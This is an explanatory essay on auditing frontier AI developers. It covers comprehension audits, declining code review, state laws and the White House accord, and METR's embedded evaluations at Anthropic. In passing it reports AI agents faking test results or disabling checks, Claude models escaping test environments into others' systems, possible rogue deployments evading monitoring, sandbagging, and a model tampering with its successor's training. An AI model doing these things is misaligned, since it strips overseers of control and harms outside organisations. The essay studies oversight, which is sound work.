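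A team that fails must pause development, and the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on the team's contribution until the team can show that it understands that contribution. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. A team that misses the meeting faces the same consequences as one that fails, until the meeting takes place. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues also want a ban on punishing individuals, since engineers who fear for their jobs have reason to hide what they don't know.

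This halt is the most original part of the proposal. Other plans would pause AI development when a model shows a sign of danger, such as a high score on a hacking test, or when computation reaches a set amount. A comprehension audit can stop a project while every test result still looks fine.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors could examine only a small share of a company's work, so they would sample it, as financial auditors sample payments. The first three columns below come from Bodkin and colleagues. The last column repeats the calculation for auditors who recognise only half of the failures in their sample.

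| Share of contributions that nobody understands well enough | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 99% chance if auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 90 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 35 |

Seventeen audits per quarter would take about 26 hours of meetings, plus a good deal more time for preparation. That is a small effort for a company that wants to know whether 25% of its work is no longer understood by anyone, but it offers poor protection against a single badly understood change. Even if all 17 audits passed, up to 16% of the company's contributions could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bodkin and colleagues say the main purpose is to detect a general loss of understanding. When failures are rarer, they rely on warning signs to direct auditors to the worst cases.

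People might also work more carefully if they expect an audit. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

### More code and fewer comments per line

The best available evidence about declining attention comes from public code. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read, comment on and approve. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026.

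The amount of code regular contributors submitted had risen by a median of 183% by the end. At least 17% of pull requests at that point showed traces of AI use, and the share made with AI is probably higher, since many programmers leave no trace of it.

The share of changes that a colleague reviewed stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. The clearest drop was among 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

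Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The figures are consistent with reviewers working as hard as before on nearly three times as much code. If the amount of code rises by 183% and the number of comments stays the same, comments per line fall to 35% of the old level. The match is only rough, because the two measurements cover somewhat different sets of changes.

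Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers may have less to say if programmers ask an AI system to tidy up their code first. None of this code came from the private projects in which the leading companies train their models, where review could be stricter or could have nearly disappeared. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as suggestive, which seems right. An auditor inside a company could measure the same things on the code from those private projects.

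### What the engineers do not have to explain

Engineers can pass a comprehension audit without knowing the root causes of their model's behaviour, or anything else about deep learning that the industry as a whole doesn't know, since everyone would fail if the rules required this knowledge.

The audit therefore tests whether people understand their work, and they can understand it well while the model does something none of them foresaw. For example, Claude's confidence dropped when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to an accident of training. The engineers who trained Claude could presumably have described the data, the code and the test results in detail, but even a good description of the training would not have led an auditor to look for that effect.

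Understanding the work does help catch other failures. A programmer who reads the code can notice that an AI agent has faked a test result, switched off a check or misunderstood the instructions. These faults may later affect a model in ways that are expensive to fix, because the model must be retrained.

Some developers doubt that people need to stay involved at all. A startup called Recursive wants AI systems to improve themselves and uses automated reviews to catch cheating. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such reviews to be adequate, and that people should keep checking until somebody does. Research showing that AI judges often share one another's mistakes supports their caution. But their own proposal hasn't been shown to be adequate either. No company has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows whether different auditors would give the same team the same grade,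 or whether teams that pass build safer models.

Competition is likely to be the harder problem. A company that halts a project because its engineers cannot explain it loses time to a rival that doesn't require an explanation. The company's own managers would enforce the halt, while auditors observed. Bodkin and colleagues accept that an outside mandate covering every leading company would work better, and they suggest starting with a trial in which failure has no binding consequences.

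### Which rules require an outside check

Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but only one requires developers to hire an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes all three laws. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and to write, publish and update a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Transparency Coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. By that description, auditors would mostly check whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself, so a vague framework would make for an easier audit than a strict one.

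California's two laws prepare for AI auditing. One sets up working groups to write standards, and the other creates a state register of auditors and forbids anyone not on it to sell AI audits. Virginia told a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The federal government has relied on a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism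 and police yourselves."

Under the accord, each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

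That wording makes the company's intentions the standard. If a company intends its filter to block half of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter blocks half, the control is operating as intended. The auditor would have no duty under the accord to object that half is too few, or to test the model for dangers the company had not thought of.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

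The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses "systemic" risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are few evaluators.

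Congress may eventually replace this mixture. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification. The signatories of the accord also acknowledged that turning their commitments into law might make sense.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because one company could hire a demanding evaluator, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would comply with the accord. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and reports that state plainly what the auditor left out. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is sound. Gujarat's plants also hired auditors who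 met the formal requirements, and those auditors missed most violations.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) takes a friendlier view of the accord. Londono calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One argument for starting with self-regulation is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like, so a government that fixed the rules in 2026 might require the wrong tests for years. California has tried to avoid this by having working groups write the standards.

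Even with better definitions, auditors would still depend on a few clients, because only a few companies build the most capable models. An auditor who loses one client may lose a large part of its income, and Bodkin and colleagues doubt that auditors who depend on voluntary access can afford to report failures. Several people who worked on the assurance levels belong to groups that evaluate AI companies, so they know this problem well but also have an interest in how governments solve it. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. The method would also allow governments to require this at level 1, where audits are already possible.

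### When good process predicts a safe product

Aviation regulators face a similar problem. They want an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the auditors' rule of dividing three by the error rate, confirming this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft, so regulators examine how the manufacturer wrote the software. For the most critical programs, developers have to trace every requirement through to code and tests, show that the tests exercised each decision in the code, and have someone other than the author check much of the work.

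This works well because engineers understand what flight software has to do and can write it down. Regulators have also learned from decades of flights and accident investigations whether aircraft built this way are safe. When a crash reveals a gap in the rules, they change the rules.

Even so, a company can follow a good process and still build an unsafe system if the requirements are wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The program did what its specification called for, so an auditor who checked only whether it operated as intended would have passed it. But a single faulty sensor could set it off, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The program contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

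A drug factory can't test every tablet, because testing a tablet destroys it, so inspectors examine how the factory makes them. Clinical trials have already tested the drug's safety in patients, and the inspectors only have to confirm that the factory is still making the same drug. A new AI model is more like a new drug than a new batch of an old one. Even if a company follows the same steps as before, the new model may have abilities and behaviors that its predecessor lacked, so the predecessor's good record doesn't show that the new model is safe.

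AI developers have little evidence that connects their processes to outcomes. Some exists for ordinary software, where a 2014 study by Shane McIntosh and colleagues found that programs with more participation in code review had fewer defects after release. Researchers could count those defects because users report crashes and wrong results, but they cannot count hidden tendencies to deceive in the same way. The certificates provide little further evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold one, and both reported in 2026 that models had got out of their test environments. There are too few companies to compare to know whether certified developers have fewer such incidents than they otherwise would.

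Critics can fairly call a clean process audit weak evidence about a model's character. If careful and careless companies were equally likely to produce a deceptive model, the audit would be no evidence about whether a model was deceptive. Michael Power's warning about auditing as ritual applies especially here, since a company can always produce more documents. The usual reply, that carelessness must make bad outcomes at least somewhat more likely, is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

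The case for process audits is much stronger when the danger comes from the company's own conduct. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. An auditor could have helped prevent this without understanding Claude, by checking whether the test computers were connected to the internet, who had approved the connection, and whether anyone was watching the traffic.

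## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An auditor can check whether a company's test computers are connected to the internet only if the company gives the auditor access. In 2026, several leading AI developers began giving outsiders much broader access. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. They can read internal documents, question engineers and study unreleased models. They then publish their conclusions, often without the supporting evidence, and the public relies on their judgement.

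### What outsiders miss

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an influential case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only exchange text with a model has to guess which inputs will make it misbehave. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for a failure step by step. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model, which is how the blue team in the sandbagging game eventually caught Cedar. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to a company's code, training data, documents and internal test results, which help auditors decide where to look for problems.

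The first four levels below follow that paper. Companies began to offer the fifth in 2026.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Why the model answered as it did, and abilities that no prompt brought out |
| Grey-box | Also see a few internal figures, such as the probability of each possible next word | Most of the model's internal activity |
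| White-box | Read the weights and internal activity, and retrain a copy | How the company trained the model and where it uses it |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Anything the company did not write down or hand over |
| Employee-like | Use the company's internal tools and question its staff | Whatever the company exempts, and whatever its staff do not know |

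Companies worry that outsiders with deep access could leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their tools on the company's own computers without taking a copy, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also looked for ways to make deep access secure. Evaluators who work on site don't need to take anything out of the building. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists this tighter security among the advantages of embedding.

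Evaluators working inside a company can also examine models earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the recent security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do harm there, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeded would depend partly on whether the company monitored every place where the model ran, which nobody can learn by testing the model. Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not affect whether the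 argument is sound.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tried a lighter form of inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what their models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, each company decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report.

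METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months.

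The finding is a judgement about what could have happened. An outsider with access only to the public models could have said something about means and perhaps motive, but very little about opportunity, because that depends on safeguards that companies keep private.

METR acknowledged that any company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, at any time before the company approved the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another withdrew. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

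The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capability.

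Most editors would also cut a weak, irrelevant claim, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss. O'Neill judged an audit useful if it showed who was trustworthy, and a report that describes four companies together without ranking them cannot show that. METR stands by its conclusions and says that later assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. A reader who commented on the summary identified the underlying problem, which is that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

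### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment examined a single company in much more depth. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 1,100 working hours, more than four times what the blue team had in the sandbagging game. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

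The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal records. The records included measurements from several stages of training, the computation spent in each area, the test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score, created by the research group Epoch AI. The table gives the rate of improvement since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate, using Bot Mutiny's figures.

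| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main analysis clearly rules out a constant rate, but one alternative method shows an increase of only 10%. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

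METR then guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the rate doubled and the contributions add, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

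### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had a contractual right to remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and list the kinds. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

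According to METR, Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, because if the report had explained which training improvements were working best, rivals could have copied them and the whole industry would have sped up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers who haven't seen the material can't tell how much of it was actually dangerous to publish.

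METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A sceptic who uses only the published figures could reasonably conclude that the speed-up is 1.4, or doubt that anyone can measure it. METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence the sceptic cannot examine.

Nuclear inspections also keep some information secret. The IAEA does not publish the layout of centrifuge halls, and the soft covers used under New START hid the design of warheads even from the inspectors. But under New START each side sent its own inspectors and trusted what they reported. Governments and Anthropic's rivals and customers have no inspectors of their own inside the company, and METR has no overseer like the PCAOB to inspect its files.

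A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in a letter with the same title).

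Byrne has the stronger argument so far. Anthropic's stated reason is that publication would help competitors, but a confidential copy for legislators would not be publication. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, or that other parliaments would make the same request, but White makes neither argument in his letter. Mowshowitz was less troubled by the redactions, which he accepted as necessary to get a report at all, but he too wanted legislators to see the full version and suggested that Congress subpoena it.

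A second evaluator with the same access could also help. If it read the redacted material and independently reached the same conclusion, the public would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement. However, two groups with similar training could still make the same mistake, as AI judges do.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic publishes its own risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. METR also thought the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially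 before fully automating it.

The August report led to a sharper disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

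Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty matters a great deal when the estimate is so close to the threshold, and an outsider could not have known about it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

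### Amodei's proposal and the five conditions

The Anthropic assessment was already under way when Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says the proposal includes independent evaluators inside AI companies and safety standards coordinated across developers and governments. The evaluators could support that coordination, because a company that slows down will want evidence that its rivals are slowing down too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedding evaluators as the first step in the plan, and reports that frontier companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

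More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and several people who run evaluation groups and would benefit from the access. The letter sets five conditions.

1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
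2. Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, through a process with a time limit.
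4. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

The letter recommends embedding in addition to other outside scrutiny and refers to a fuller standard, AEF-1, for the detailed terms. GovAI's paper calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The assessments would first cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

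Anthropic announced its own terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) on 15 October. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied between projects.

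| Work | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
| Pilot with four companies | Internal models and private information | No veto over the public report, but could redact its own private information or leave silently |
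| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any information that was not public |
| Terms Anthropic announced in October | What Anthropic's own risk staff use, roughly | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the terms in the first row in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusion. The veto had no visible effect in that case, although knowing about a veto can influence what an evaluator writes.

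The October terms come closer to the Forum's letter. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted material. The narrow categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model design, and the last could still cover much of what METR would most like to publish.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators meets the second condition better than the first. The company is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so the letter's bar on other significant business would seem to exclude it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts financial auditors from consulting for the companies they audit for the same reason.

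The fifth condition has also proved fragile. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers can at least draw the unfavourable conclusion that Brundage and colleagues recommend in such cases.

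### Whether evaluators can stay independent

In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026). Much of the doubt about embedding concerns capture, which happens when inspectors come to serve the interests of the party they inspect. This can happen without bribery, because evaluators who share an office with engineers for months may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hope to join them.

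In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company, once consulted for it or have a job offer pending. Its rules on ties through family and friends are weak, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can remove the most important pressure, which is that an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

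The concern about job offers is realistic. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, so it agrees with its critics that this pressure exists.

It has still published unwelcome findings, including the criticism of the February report and the dispute over the factor of two. These are good evidence against complete capture, but weaker evidence against mild capture, where an evaluator publishes most of what it finds and leaves out a few of the hardest points, because readers see only what it decided to publish.

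Embedded evaluators may be worth having even if companies partly capture them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside tester would find 40% of a company's serious problems and report them all, while an embedded evaluator would find 90% but stay silent about some. The public would learn about more problems from the embedded evaluator unless it suppressed at least 56% of its findings. This comparison is too generous to the embedded evaluator if it suppresses the worst problems first. People would also find a clean report more reassuring if it came from someone who supposedly saw everything, so they would be worse off if it was wrong.

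Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But when David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for its president in 2009, he found examiners who deferred to the banks and feared speaking up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had wanted her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

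Better evidence comes from smaller American banks, which state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules. They attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and found no sign that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained it. The result suggests that whom an evaluator answers to may matter more than its staff's career plans, and that alternating between evaluators can expose leniency.

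Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot send them away or cancel a line of inquiry. Since 2004, federal law has also made a bank's senior examiner wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for that bank. An AI company's cooperation is voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, in the same month that Amodei called for more outside evaluation. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would remove the threat of losing access, which disclosure cannot do.

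### Questions that nobody inside can answer

Embedding evaluators in a company works best when someone there already knows the answer to their questions. METR found the doubts in Anthropic's private risk report by reading it. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier public Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

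Access is much less useful for problems that the company hasn't solved for itself. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. If Anthropic had published all of it, readers would have learned why the experts were uncertain but might have been no more certain themselves. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

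Engineers interviewed by an evaluator know what they did last week, but they may be poor judges of how much faster AI made them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up by about 20%, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, but the experiment shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. Fifteen engineers could all answer frankly and still make the same mistake. And if engineers no longer understand the code that AI wrote for them, as Bodkin and colleagues fear, questioning them will not help an evaluator understand it either.

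Test scores have limits that inside access cannot remove. Anthropic's tests, like METR's own, are becoming too easy to measure further progress. METR is also unsure how closely scores on well-specified tasks track ability in ordinary work. An embedded evaluator who suspects sandbagging is in much the same position as the blue team in the auditing game. The evaluator could find out whether staff share the suspicion, but the staff have no reliable test for sandbagging either.

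Access to internal information was not enough to settle the dispute over the early warning threshold. METR read Anthropic's private report and had extensive internal data, but still disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold. Settling such a dispute would also require a threshold that everyone interprets the same way and a measurement precise enough to show which side of it a model is on.
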